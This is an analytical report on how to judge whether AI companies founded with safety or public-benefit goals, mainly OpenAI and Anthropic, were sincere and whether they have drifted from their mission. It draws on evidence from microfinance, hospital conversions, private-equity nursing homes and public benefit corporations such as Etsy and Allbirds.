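# Assessing sincerity and mission drift in AI companies founded on safety or public-benefit goals

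## The companies, their promises and the terms used to judge them

Mission drift is a lasting shift in an organisation's actual priorities away from its stated purpose, whether or not anyone intended it. Management scholars have mostly studied it in social enterprises, which are businesses that exist to solve a social problem. The same concern now applies to a few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Their founders said they would put safety, or the benefit of humanity, before profit, and the companies now depend on very large sums from investors who expect a return. Nobody can inspect a founder's intentions directly, so outsiders have to use public documents, testimony and conduct to judge whether the founders meant their promise and whether it still governs the business.

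The main cases are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### How the two companies came to their present form

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. When it announced its founding on 11 December 2015, it said its goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Sam Altman and Elon Musk co-chaired it. Donors had committed $1 billion, of which the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years.

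That forecast did not last. On 11 March 2019, OpenAI (2019) said that the most impressive AI systems needed ever more computing power and that it would have to invest billions of dollars, so it had set up a "capped-profit" company underneath the nonprofit. Investors in the first round could earn up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond the cap went to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board kept control. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to its Charter, its published principles, came before their own financial stake.

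In December 2024 OpenAI's leaders proposed to end the nonprofit's control and give it shares in exchange. Critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, and in May 2025 the nonprofit's chairman dropped the proposal to end its control, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The revised plan took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), a legal form explained below. When the plan took effect, the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

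The same change removed the caps. This matters because, under the 2019 terms, the nonprofit would have received everything above the caps if OpenAI had succeeded on the scale its founders hoped for. Now all the owners hold the same kind of share and gain in proportion to their holdings. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to acquire more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years.

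Anthropic, by contrast, had shareholders from the start. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it as a PBC in 2021. TIME reported in 2024 that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier written most of OpenAI's Charter. In 2023 the founders added the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), a group of trustees with no financial stake who would in time elect a majority of the directors. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, the largest in history according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026).

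Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are useful comparisons. The first two are ordinary for-profit businesses. According to the Future of Life Institute, Elon Musk's company xAI became a benefit corporation under Nevada law in April 2023, ended that status in May 2024, and was still claiming it in court a year later.

### What a public benefit corporation is

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects. In an ordinary company, directors who turn down a profitable product because they think it is dangerous may have to explain themselves to shareholders, who elect them and can sue them. The PBC form gives directors legal protection for such a decision. The company states its public benefit in its founding documents. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration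 Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives its public benefit as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

Delaware's PBC law requires directors to balance interests but does not say how much weight each should get. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME that the form gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate". Some legal scholars doubt that it adds much flexibility. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, reports their argument that courts already defer to the business decisions of careful directors without conflicts of interest, so the board of an ordinary corporation can usually consider the public too.

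PBC status alone is therefore weak evidence of anything. It allows a board to put safety first but does not require it to. A company can also give the status up, as xAI did after thirteen months. For OpenAI, the form is arguably a weaker commitment than the 2019 paperwork, which put the Charter ahead of investors. How far the Foundation's power over the board makes up for this depends on who can overrule whom, which PBC status does not determine.

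### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about these companies usually mix up three questions. The first is whether the founders were sincere, meaning that their stated beliefs and intentions matched their actual ones at the time. The second is whether the company has kept to its purpose since then. The third is whether it could keep to that purpose under strong pressure from investors or rivals.

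In a hypothetical case, Maria starts a company because she sincerely wants to make cheap tests for arsenic in village wells. Mining firms pay twenty times as much per test, and her sales staff earn commission, so they call on the mines first. No one decides to give up on the villages, but after six years nine tests in ten go to mines. Maria still talks about wells in every speech but has not looked at the sales breakdown for a long time. Tom starts a rival firm. He doesn't care about the villages and took up the cause because a development bank was offering cheap loans to anyone who did. His loan contract requires him to sell half his tests to villages at cost. The bank checks, and six years later half his tests still go to villages.

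Maria's company has drifted even though she was sincere. Tom was insincere, and his company has kept its promise so far only because the loan contract requires it to. Its record therefore doesn't show what it will do once he has paid off the loan.

In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI wrote that it believed it could build the most value by working exclusively on new AI technologies, "not commercial products". The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 shows that the company changed course, but it is little evidence of whether Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who signed the announcement, believed that sentence when they wrote it. To show that they did not, a critic would need evidence from 2019, such as private messages or plans that contradicted the public text. Proof that they did believe it would not show that the company kept to its purpose afterwards.

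### What counts as drift

These companies are hybrids, organisations that pursue a social mission by market means. OpenAI used the word "hybrid" for its capped-profit company. Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair (2014), in *The governance of social enterprises*, identify two difficulties in governing hybrids. A hybrid is accountable for both social and financial results, and it is accountable to several groups that want different things. The board must maintain the right priority among the aims when they conflict, and if it fails, the company drifts from its mission.

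Organisations change all the time, and not every change counts as mission drift. *Anchors Aweigh* (Grimes, Williams and Zhao, 2019) defines mission drift as a break, perceived by outsiders, between what an organisation does and the image they have formed of it. The paper classifies changes by whether leaders designed and supervised them or they came about piecemeal. It also separates changes to the core of the business (whom it serves, what it offers, how it attracts money) from changes at the edge, such as administration. Under this scheme, OpenAI's restructurings of 2019 and 2025 were designed changes to the core, since they altered how the organisation raises money.

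Outsiders may judge such a change inauthentic or see it as a sensible response to new conditions, and Grimes and his co-authors do not conclude that it is bad. Disney got both reactions. Critics called an adult-themed film of the early 1980s inappropriate for the company, while industry experts said a later, less child-friendly release under its family label showed that Disney recognized how the market had changed. Writing for investors in Barron's, Grimes (2019) called it "lazy and often false" to assume that a new direction must do damage.

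This is partly right, since a nonprofit that needed billions and had no way to raise them would have served nobody. But if drift is defined by perception, a company with excellent publicity could abandon its purpose without counting as having drifted. This report therefore defines drift by a company's actual priorities. Outsiders' impressions are evidence about those priorities and can be wrong in either direction.

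Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020) raise two other objections in *Anchors Aweigh?*, a reply to the earlier paper. They point out that past research kept the word "drift" for slow, unintended change that people often recognise only in retrospect, and that the word loses its distinct meaning if it also covers deliberate changes of strategy. This may be a serious problem for scholars building a theory, but it matters less to someone judging a company, because the public loses the promised benefit either way and intention is still considered when assessing sincerity.

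Varendh-Mansson and colleagues also raise an objection that is harder to answer. Grimes and colleagues assume a single purpose that everyone understands, but most organisations have several. Some firms pursue their aims in separate units, but when a firm combines them, observers have no fixed point from which to measure drift. In their example, a nanotechnology start-up puts more effort into scientific research. One observer sees it drifting away from selling products, while another sees it investing in future products.

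Both AI companies link their public and commercial aims in this way. Anthropic holds that it must train models among the best in the world to do good safety research on them. OpenAI's board chair wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the more the company succeeds, the more the nonprofit's stake will be worth and the more the nonprofit can spend on philanthropy (Taylor, 2025). On either theory, a bigger business serves the mission better, so almost any commercial step can be defended as serving it. An assessor who accepts the theory without conditions will never find drift, but rejecting it outright would make every sale count as drift. Assessors therefore need to write down beforehand what would show the public aim losing to the commercial one, such as a safeguard dropped to meet a launch date or a research budget that shrinks while revenue grows.

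It also helps to establish the exact wording of the purpose and its date. Taylor presents OpenAI's mission as unchanged since 2015. That mission is for artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work) to benefit all of humanity. The beneficiary is the same in both documents, but the later one omits the freedom from any need for financial return, which the founders included in their second sentence in 2015. Whether the mission has changed depends on whether that clause was part of the purpose or part of the plan for carrying it out, and reasonable people disagree about that.

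Even the old text needs checking, because copies of OpenAI's founding announcement differ. In the version on OpenAI's website today, the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), which posted a copy on the day of the announcement, has "as is possible safely". An editor may simply have tidied the sentence, and the difference proves nothing about motive, but it does change how one reads the promise. If anything, the older wording favours OpenAI, since offering to spread AI only as widely as was safe left the founders room to hold some of it back.

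### How drift happens without bad faith

Most theories of drift do not assume that anyone acted in bad faith. *From mission drift to practice drift* describes drift as growing out of tensions in an organisation's work, without its members intending, noticing or wanting it. Maria's company is an example, as is a church in a study that Grimes and colleagues cite, where small decisions amplified one another until the congregation had departed radically from its old ways.

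One route to mission drift is goal displacement, in which people pursue a means for so long that it replaces the end. Grimes and colleagues discuss another study, of liberal arts colleges that adopted software and methods for managing enrolment as a routine administrative step. These brought in market values that nobody had planned for and that conflicted with the colleges' older commitment to teaching. In AI, the obvious candidate for such a means is the race to have the best model. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, a research group, told TIME that "the overwhelming priority at Anthropic is to keep up at the frontier". That is one outsider's opinion, and it is compatible with the company's own theory that useful safety research happens at the frontier. It would be a sign of displacement if the company kept racing after its own evidence suggested that racing had stopped helping.

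Grimes and colleagues argue that leaders who depend on funders and have little freedom over their resources turn their attention to whoever controls the largest share. Unless these leaders have money of their own or rules that shield them, they end up changing the core of the business. Spare resources can also change the core, because they let staff follow pet projects.

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales apply a version of the argument to companies with many small shareholders and call it amoral drift. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* sets out the steps. A bidder offers a good price for a company, planning to raise profits by dropping its ethical commitments. Each shareholder may prefer to keep the commitments, but she knows that her few shares will not decide the outcome, so she feels no responsibility for it and sells. The directors foresee this and drop the commitments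 themselves to keep control. The special voting rights at OpenAI and Anthropic make such a hostile bid difficult. The Harvard chapter still predicts drift at both companies, because employees and suppliers with a large stake in future profits can press for profit just as hard as shareholders.

The remaining mechanism is the separation of formal policy from daily work. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described organisations that adopt formal policies because outsiders expect them, then keep those policies apart from daily work so that the two don't interfere. The people who drafted the policy may have meant it sincerely. Grimes points to large banks that wrote of integrity and trust in their mission statements while their high-risk behaviour helped cause the financial crisis. A safety policy on a company's website is open to the same suspicion, and to answer it the company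 needs to point to a decision that the policy changed.

If even sincere people can drift from their mission, an assessment does better to start with comparable organizations than with the founders' character. The first question is how often older businesses and charities that also had a public purpose and needed money kept to that purpose. That frequency, the base rate, is a first estimate, which evidence about the particular company then raises or lowers. The next step is to examine the company's conduct: what it promised, which promises it kept or rewrote and why, what it gave up for its purpose, and what insiders and private records reveal. Control rights and outside pressures come last because they help predict what the company would do in a harder test than any it has yet faced.

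## Evidence on mission drift from microfinance, hospitals and nursing homes

To estimate how often money leads organisations away from their purpose, researchers need to compare many that went through a similar change with others that did not, using an outcome measured in both groups. AI companies are too few and too young for this comparison. Hundreds of American hospitals and well over a thousand nursing homes have changed owners in recent decades, and researchers have compared their staffing, patients and death rates before and after. Researchers have also followed several hundred microfinance lenders.

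Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002), in *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?*, give two reasons for studying changes in hospital ownership instead of comparing nonprofit and for-profit hospitals. A hospital that changes owners stays in the same place, so differences between rich and poor districts do not distort the comparison. State attorneys general also have to rule on these changes, as OpenAI's critics asked them to do.

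### Microfinance and average loan size

Microfinance institutions make very small loans to very poor people. Few institutions record how poor their borrowers are, so researchers usually look at the average amount lent per borrower. Because poorer people tend to borrow less, a rising average suggests that a lender has moved to better-off customers.

Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance mission drift?*, applied this test to 379 lenders in 74 countries between 1998 and 2008, using rating agencies' data. They had no control group of lenders free from commercial pressure, so they compared lenders with one another and over time. The average loan was smaller in 2007 than in 1999, although income per head in developing countries nearly doubled over roughly the same period. Lending to rural customers and to groups, whose members guarantee each other's loans in place of collateral, had grown,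 but lenders' preference for women had weakened. On balance, they found no industry-wide drift.

They did find the pressure that critics worry about. In a simplified version of their model, a lender earns a margin on each dollar it lends, and

average loan = (profit per borrower + cost per borrower) ÷ margin.

Suppose a lender earns a margin of 20 cents on each dollar lent and spends $30 a year serving each borrower. It breaks even on an average loan of $150. If its owners want a profit of $15 per borrower, the average loan has to rise to $225, which shuts out the poorest. If the lender also halves its costs, it can make that profit on an average loan of $150. Consistent with this example, the estimates linked both higher profit and higher cost per borrower to larger loans, and the effect of cost was about 1.5 times that of profit. Lenders that became more efficient could therefore make the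 profit their owners wanted and still serve the poor.

Most of the earlier studies that Mersland and Strøm review support their finding, including one of 124 lenders in 49 countries and another of 39 that had changed from charities into regulated financial institutions. An older set of country studies, however, found a trade-off between reaching the poorest and covering costs. Mersland and Strøm's result has two limits. Lenders mostly sought a rating to attract outside money, so the sample leaves out many that never wanted investors. Mersland and Strøm also did not separately analyze the lenders that had switched from nonprofit to for-profit, and they called for others to do so.

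Researchers still disagree about drift in microfinance, partly because they have no agreed measure of it. A lender's average loan can rise because old customers have prospered and want to borrow more, or because the lender has added some large loans whose profits pay for the small ones. In both cases the lender would seem to be drifting even though it served the poor as well as before. Drift can also occur without a rise in average loan size, because a lender can raise its profit by charging more interest.

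Banco Compartamos, a Mexican lender, was at the center of microfinance's biggest dispute over interest rates. It grew out of a charity that had received grants from CGAP, a development group focused on finance for the poor, and from the US aid agency. It became a for-profit company in 2000 and had 616,000 borrowers by the end of 2006. Its shareholders had paid about $6 million for their shares, according to CGAP (2007). The bank went public on 20 April 2007 in a $450 million offering, and Salon (2007) reported that the share price rose 22% on the first day. Borrowers were paying interest of around 100% a year. The bank's return on equity, its yearly profit as a share of the owners' capital, was above 50%, which Salmon (2007), in *Outsize Returns From Investing in Microfinance*, called more or less unheard of in banking.

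Not all of the gain went to individuals. According to *What Would Leland Stanford Do* (2007), the original charity held 39.2% of the shares at the time of the listing, and the bank's directors and managers held 23.7%. Most of the rest belonged to a fund run by the microfinance organisation ACCION and to the World Bank's private-sector arm.

Critics objected that the profits came from poor clients. Alex Counts of the Grameen Foundation said these clients "were generating the profits but they were excluded from them" (quoted in *For good and for profit*, 2008). According to the same post, costs fell after 2000 while interest rates stayed high. Rosenberg (2010), a consultant who wrote CGAP's study of the listing, said the trouble began when the bank, whose proceeds had previously gone to development, became a private company to get the licence it needed to expand.

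The Economist's *Poor people, rich returns* (2008) reported that the bank's backers saw the listing as evidence that the profit motive could lift far more people out of poverty than charity. A blogger made the case at more length in *On the effects of for profit micro-lending (at Compartamos, Mexico)* (2014), arguing that borrowers had freely chosen Compartamos, that its rates were competitive, and that it outgrew its rivals because it reinvested its profits. The blogger blamed supposedly nonprofit lenders, saying they had spent their money on bureaucracy and lavish salaries.

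Reinvestment may well explain the growth, but it doesn't explain why a bank earning more than 50% a year couldn't have charged less and still grown, perhaps more slowly. Mersland and Strøm hoped that efficiency would protect poor borrowers, but when Compartamos became more efficient, its owners kept much of the benefit. Whether this was drift depends on whether the purpose was to reach as many poor people as possible or to leave each of them better off. Average loan size doesn't settle that question because it measures neither the price of a loan nor its effect on the borrower.

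### Hospitals that became for-profit

Hospital researchers have a firmer measure, because deaths are hard to hide or redefine. In a 2014 study, Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha compared changes at 237 American hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with changes over the same years at 631 similar hospitals that did not convert. Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converting hospitals and 0.4 at the others (Healio, 2014). Changes in death rates, standard measures of care, and the proportions of poor, disabled and minority patients did not differ between the two groups. Jha concluded that a focus on ownership was "a distraction" for anyone who wanted better hospital care (Harvard Gazette, *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health*, 2014).

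Joynt was more guarded, telling Fierce Healthcare in *Hospitals that switch to for-profit status do not harm patient care* that quality had not suffered "in the ways that we could measure quality". The data came from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older people. The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* points out that the team had no reliable measure of charity care and could not rule out that it had fallen.

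Herpfer, Lin and Maturana (2024), in *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders*, followed 5,064 hospitals that began as nonprofit or government-run, 509 of which converted between 1991 and 2019. Hospitals often convert as a last resort before closing, so a later decline might have happened anyway. To help separate the effect of conversion from the effect of being in trouble, the researchers used state laws that made conversion harder. These laws affect whether a hospital converts but should not otherwise affect how it treats patients.

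Converted hospitals spent less on emergency rooms and saw fewer patients there. They treated fewer people on Medicaid, the public insurance for the poor, which pays hospitals low rates. They kept fewer intensive care beds for trauma and psychiatric patients, cut back on social workers and did more of the profitable kinds of surgery. Patient satisfaction fell. Emergency rooms at nearby nonprofit hospitals filled up with patients the converted hospitals no longer saw.

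The two sets of results are mostly consistent. After the hospitals converted, death rates among their older, insured patients stayed about the same, but the hospitals reduced care for people who could not pay. An assessor who checked only death rates would have missed that reduction.

Herpfer and his co-authors also noticed that the services that shrank were ones American hospitals must provide to keep their tax exemption. Nonprofit hospitals may have offered them partly because the tax authority required it, much as Tom, the insincere founder in the earlier example, sold tests to villages because his loan contract required it. The services shrank once the requirement no longer applied. The converted hospitals were no more profitable overall, because new taxes and lost public support offset their gains.

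An older study by Picone and colleagues found worse outcomes after conversions. It examined 73,503 hospital admissions of older patients between 1984 and 1995, at 3,645 hospitals, 133 of which became for-profit. One to two years after conversion, a patient's chance of dying within a year of admission was about 9 percentage points higher than it had been five or more years before conversion. That estimate is imprecise, with a range of roughly 2 to 17 points. Employment and wages dropped at the time of conversion and then partly recovered. By the third year, the main analysis no longer showed an increase in deaths, though an alternative method still showed one of about 5 points. Hospitals that converted from for-profit to nonprofit or government ownership had no such increase.

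Joynt, Orav and Jha suggested that results from the 1990s might no longer apply because the government and patient-safety groups had since begun publishing hospitals' quality scores. This may be part of the explanation, but Duggan, Gupta and colleagues found harm well into the era of published scores. In *The Impact of Privatization* (2023), they studied 258 government hospitals that passed to private operators between 2000 and 2018. They estimated about 920 additional deaths a year by the end of that period, against annual savings of $694 million for local governments. These hospitals had been government-run, however, so the results may be a poor guide to what happens when a private charity converts.

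### What private equity did to care

Private equity firms buy companies largely with borrowed money and usually aim to sell them within three to seven years. Their managers typically keep a fifth of any gain, which gives them a stronger reason to raise profits quickly than most owners have.

*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) compares 1,674 American nursing homes bought by private equity firms with other for-profit homes. It therefore measures the effect of strengthening an existing profit motive rather than of losing a nonprofit purpose. The sample was 4.2 million Medicare patients on short stays, about one in six of whom died during the stay or in the following 90 days.

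In a simple comparison of the homes before and after the purchases, deaths rose by about 2%. But the homes had started to admit healthier patients, which hid part of the harm. A corrected estimate used the distance between patients and homes, because families tend to choose the nearest home whoever owns it. In that estimate, deaths rose by 11%, or nearly two more for every hundred patients. Nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient. The homes employed more registered nurses, though, and some patients seem to have benefited slightly.

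Braun, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Private Equity Investment in US Nursing Homes*, found a similar pattern among long-stay residents, with more emergency visits and hospital admissions for conditions that good routine care can often manage. Some earlier studies, including one of five chains in Ohio, found little decline in quality, but the Ohio researchers did not examine deaths. In *Care or Profit?*, Orewa, Karabukayeva and colleagues (2025) reviewed twelve studies and found that private equity ownership was associated with higher mortality, more hospital admissions and more breaches of care standards, though some care processes improved.

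Two studies from September 2025 reached opposite conclusions about whether deaths rise after private equity firms buy hospitals. Miller's *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity* describes a comparison of 49 hospitals bought by these firms with 293 similar ones. After the purchase, emergency departments had seven more deaths per 10,000 visits, on a base of 52, and had cut spending on salaries by 18%. Janet Gao and her co-authors, in a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reported no increase in deaths. They said the lasting job cuts were among administrators, while the numbers of nurses and doctors dropped and then recovered. Patient satisfaction fell in this study too.

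The findings may conflict partly because the teams measured different things. Gao's team looked at deaths across the hospital over as long as eight years, while the other team looked at emergency rooms and intensive care, where thin staffing is likely to do the most damage. Gao's team also found that hospitals bought by other for-profit companies had a 16% chance of closing within eight years, compared with 2% for those bought by private equity firms. Some of the hospitals that private equity firms bought might otherwise have closed, so a fair judgement of drift has to take into account what would have happened without the investors.

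### Why the results differ

Gupta and colleagues cite research in which product quality and workplace safety improved after private equity buyouts, mostly in industries where customers can judge what they are buying and pay for it themselves. In nursing homes, by contrast, families have trouble judging quality, published ratings have little effect on where people go, and the government provides about 75% of the average home's revenue at rates that don't depend on quality. The decline in quality was concentrated in homes that got an above-average share of their income from Medicare.

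Picone and colleagues had predicted much the same for hospitals. A profit-seeking hospital has reason to spend on things patients notice, such as pleasant rooms and good food, and to save on things they don't, such as tests or planning for their return home. The fall in patient satisfaction doesn't fit this prediction neatly, since patients know when they are dissatisfied. They may have had no other hospital nearby, or the cuts may have been less carefully targeted than the theory assumes.

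### How far this carries over to AI companies

A business that buys an AI model can tell within days whether the model writes working code, but not how long the developer spent testing whether it would help someone build a weapon, or whether a manager overruled a worried tester. Most of the people such a weapon would harm are not customers. If AI companies follow the same pattern as the hospitals, investors' pressure will leave the quality of the product intact, and drift will begin in safety work that buyers neither see nor pay for. Some safety work should hold up better, because a developer whose model deletes a client's files will lose the client.

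The comparison is loose in other respects. Many of the hospitals were failing when they converted, while OpenAI and Anthropic have sought money to grow. Neither company made a clean switch from nonprofit to for-profit, since OpenAI's nonprofit kept control and Anthropic was never a nonprofit. The studies also report average changes across groups of organisations, some of which may have kept their purpose entirely. They don't report the share that drifted, so any percentage quoted as the base rate for an AI company is unfounded.

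The greatest difficulty is measurement. Researchers could see the decline in nursing homes from deaths, but the disaster that the founders of AI companies say they fear may never have happened before, so assessors can't tell from a clean record whether a company was careful or lucky. They have to rely on inputs instead, such as the number of safety staff or the weeks spent on testing. Nursing home researchers could confirm that fewer hours of care went with more deaths, but nobody can yet run a similar check for AI safety work. A company might double its safety team and ignore everything the team recommends, and headcount could then mislead assessors as average loan size did at Compartamos.

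Even the recovery in the hospitals Picone et al. studied depended on a visible result. They favor the explanation that the new managers cut skilled staff, saw patients do worse and relented. An AI company that cut its safety work too far might get no such warning before the harm was done.

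## What became of other companies with a public-benefit purpose

The hospital and nursing home studies can't show how a single company behaved when keeping its promise began to cost money, and nursing homes are not much like technology firms. Histories of individual companies help with both problems, although journalists and scholars prefer to write about the ones that ended badly.

### Etsy and Google

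Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, became a certified B Corp in 2012. The nonprofit B Lab gives this certificate to companies that do well on its assessment of social and environmental conduct. The certificate does not make a company a PBC, and Etsy was an ordinary Delaware corporation when it went public in 2015. Investors soon complained of slowing growth and high costs. In 2017, as Dammann recounts in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (2024), Etsy fired its chief executive of six years, disbanded the team that monitored its social and environmental work, and let the certificate lapse.

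The new chief executive, Josh Silverman, gave a technical reason for the last of these. B Lab required certified Delaware companies to become PBCs, and he called conversion "a complicated, and untested process for existing public companies", according to EcommerceBytes' *Etsy Gives Up B Corp Status to Maintain Corporate Structure*. His description was fair, since Delaware law then required the holders of two-thirds of the shares to approve a conversion, and no listed company converted until 2021, after the state had lowered the threshold to a simple majority. But Etsy had earlier planned to convert, and it shelved the plan in the same year it began cutting costs. More than 150 people, some of them Etsy sellers, signed a petition asking the board to respect the company's ethical mission, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Can do good ethos survive public ownership*.

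Etsy kept some of its public purpose. It had published social and environmental goals in October 2017, and Silverman promised to report on progress towards them and planned to build them into employees' individual performance goals, including his own. The important change was that Etsy was no longer checked by B Lab, which could withdraw its certificate if the company's score fell. Etsy set the new goals itself and reported on them to a committee of its own board.

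Google made a looser promise in its 2004 IPO prospectus, which prominently featured the motto "Don't be evil". The motto was not binding, and critics have since accused Google of abandoning it (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). In 2018 Google moved the phrase from the opening of its code of conduct to the closing line. It is hard to say whether Google has broken the promise, because people who disagree about the company usually disagree about what counts as evil. Google's later promise about weapons is a better test because it is more exact.

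The founders also kept shares with ten votes each, so outside investors could never outvote them or force Google to drift from its mission.

### Public benefit corporations on the stock market

Few PBCs have traded on a stock exchange. Dammann, a law professor, searched the filings of American listed companies, excluding shell companies, and found nineteen up to the end of 2023, though his year-by-year table adds up to twenty. Seventeen were still registered then.

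The law does little to keep such a company a PBC. Under Delaware's standard rules, a PBC becomes an ordinary corporation again if its board proposes the change and the holders of a simple majority of the shares agree. A company can write a higher threshold into its charter, but only four of the nineteen had done so to protect their public benefit, while thirteen others had set higher thresholds to protect different parts of their charters. Nine had given some shares extra votes, which usually lets founders keep control and so protects the purpose only for as long as they care about it.

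The university operator Laureate Education was the first public benefit corporation to go public. It had a million students in 25 countries and raised $490 million, according to CSRwire's *First Benefit Corporation Goes Public* (2017). By the end of 2025 it had sold most of that network and kept five institutions in Mexico and Peru, with about 497,700 students. Laureate Education's *2025 Annual Report* records its highest operating margin ever and more than $200 million spent on share buybacks. Half of its new students were the first in their families to attend university.

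Laureate still presents itself as a public benefit corporation, but it is much less clear whether it has drifted from its mission. It may have concentrated on the countries where it taught best, those where it earned most, or countries that were both, and its legal form would be the same in each case.

Veeva, which sells software to drug companies, listed in 2013 as an ordinary corporation and in 2021 became the first public company to convert to a public benefit corporation (PBC), according to its *2025 PBC Report* (2025). It was still a PBC when it sent out its *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders* (2026). The public benefit it proposed to shareholders was to make the industries it serves more productive and to create high-quality jobs. Almost any successful software company does both. A purpose that never conflicts with the business is easy to keep, so an assessor can learn little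 from Veeva's five years of keeping it.

Four other companies have also remained PBCs. Lemonade, an insurer that gives part of its unclaimed premiums to charity, described itself as a PBC in its *Notice of Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026). In November 2026, Ortutay named Warby Parker, which donates a pair of glasses for each pair it sells, as one of the publicly traded PBCs. Vital Farms, which sells eggs from hens kept on pasture, and Coursera, which offers online courses, were still PBCs in 2025. Each company's good cause also attracts customers, and none has publicly had to choose between its purpose and a large part of its income.

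Allbirds did lose its PBC status. It made shoes from wool and other natural materials, listed in 2021 as a PBC with an environmental purpose, and then lost money for years. In March 2026 it agreed to sell the shoe business. Quartr's *Allbirds (BIRD) Proxy filing summary* describes plans to change the company's name, pay a special dividend, and buy specialised chips to earn money from AI computing. Shareholders also had to vote on removing the public benefit from the charter, a change the company attributed to the sale, according to Quartr's *Allbirds (BIRD) AGM 2026 summary* (2026).

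Allbirds' shareholders approved the charter change on 3 June 2026 by 26,898,660 votes to 28,038 (Allbirds, *Form 8-K*, 2026). With 99.9% of the votes cast in favour, a higher threshold would have made little difference unless too few shareholders had voted to meet it. But the company had almost nothing left to protect, because its purpose was tied to a failing shoe business and no legal form could create demand for its shoes.

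Courts have had little chance to test the form either. A Delaware judge first ruled on the duties of PBC directors on 29 July 2026, thirteen years after the state created the form, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026). A private PBC had borrowed from two of its investors on terms that would raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued the directors who had negotiated the deal. In an ordinary corporation, directors who sell control must seek the best price for shareholders. The judge held that PBC directors must instead balance price against the public benefit and the interests of the people affected, and he dismissed the case.

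This gives a board useful protection. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's high offer in 2022 whatever they thought of him as an owner, and that a public benefit charter is meant to prevent that. But the shareholders in the Delaware case were complaining about money, and no Delaware court had yet decided a complaint that a board had neglected its public benefit. Few people could bring such a complaint, because the intended beneficiaries have no right to sue and shareholders in a listed PBC need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth. The judge also applied a lenient standard, under which an informed decision by directors without a conflict of interest stands unless no sensible person would approve it.

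### DeepMind, xAI and Inflection

DeepMind's founders sought protection by contract when they sold their London laboratory to Google in 2014. Google promised that nobody would use the laboratory's technology for military purposes and agreed to set up an ethics board, but it never disclosed who sat on the board or what the board decided. For several years DeepMind's leaders negotiated for more protection, including a legal structure that would have given an independent body control over the laboratory's most powerful systems. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks without granting that structure. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its own AI research group.

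The founders were negotiating with Google after it had already bought their company. They could threaten to resign, but they had no votes or charter to rely on, and by then they depended on Google for computing power and salaries. They might have got better terms before the sale, when Google could have lost the deal by refusing.

Google kept its promise about weapons for longer. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025, less than seven years later, it removed those exclusions. Demis Hassabis, the DeepMind co-founder who runs the merged laboratory, co-signed the announcement, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national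 security. The pledge was far more specific than "Don't be evil", so everyone could see when it ended, but Google could still delete it without anyone else's approval.

Musk's company xAI at first had a firmer legal commitment to its mission, as a Nevada benefit corporation with the purpose of advancing scientific discovery and deepening "understanding of the universe". According to the Future of Life Institute, Nevada's attorney general can sue a benefit corporation that strays from its mission, unlike Delaware's. xAI had dropped the status by May 2024 without announcing it publicly. The Institute's comparison of AI companies, which covers events up to May 2025, still listed xAI as a benefit corporation. The public had little chance of objecting to a change that an organisation studying these companies missed for a year. No one outside xAI knows why the company dropped the status, and the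 reason may have been administrative.

Inflection kept its PBC status even after it lost most of its staff and changed its business. Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder, started it in 2022 as a PBC to build a kind and supportive chatbot, and it raised $1.3 billion the following year. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, a second co-founder and most of the roughly seventy staff, and reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models. The company continued under new management, selling AI systems to businesses. British competition authorities later decided that the hiring amounted to a merger, but allowed it.

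A public benefit charter binds a company's directors but not its employees, who can take what they know to a firm that has made no such promise. Dammann worries that a hostile buyer could acquire a PBC's shares and vote to remove its public-benefit purpose, but Microsoft hired a PBC's employees without buying its shares.

### Foundation-owned companies and Patagonia

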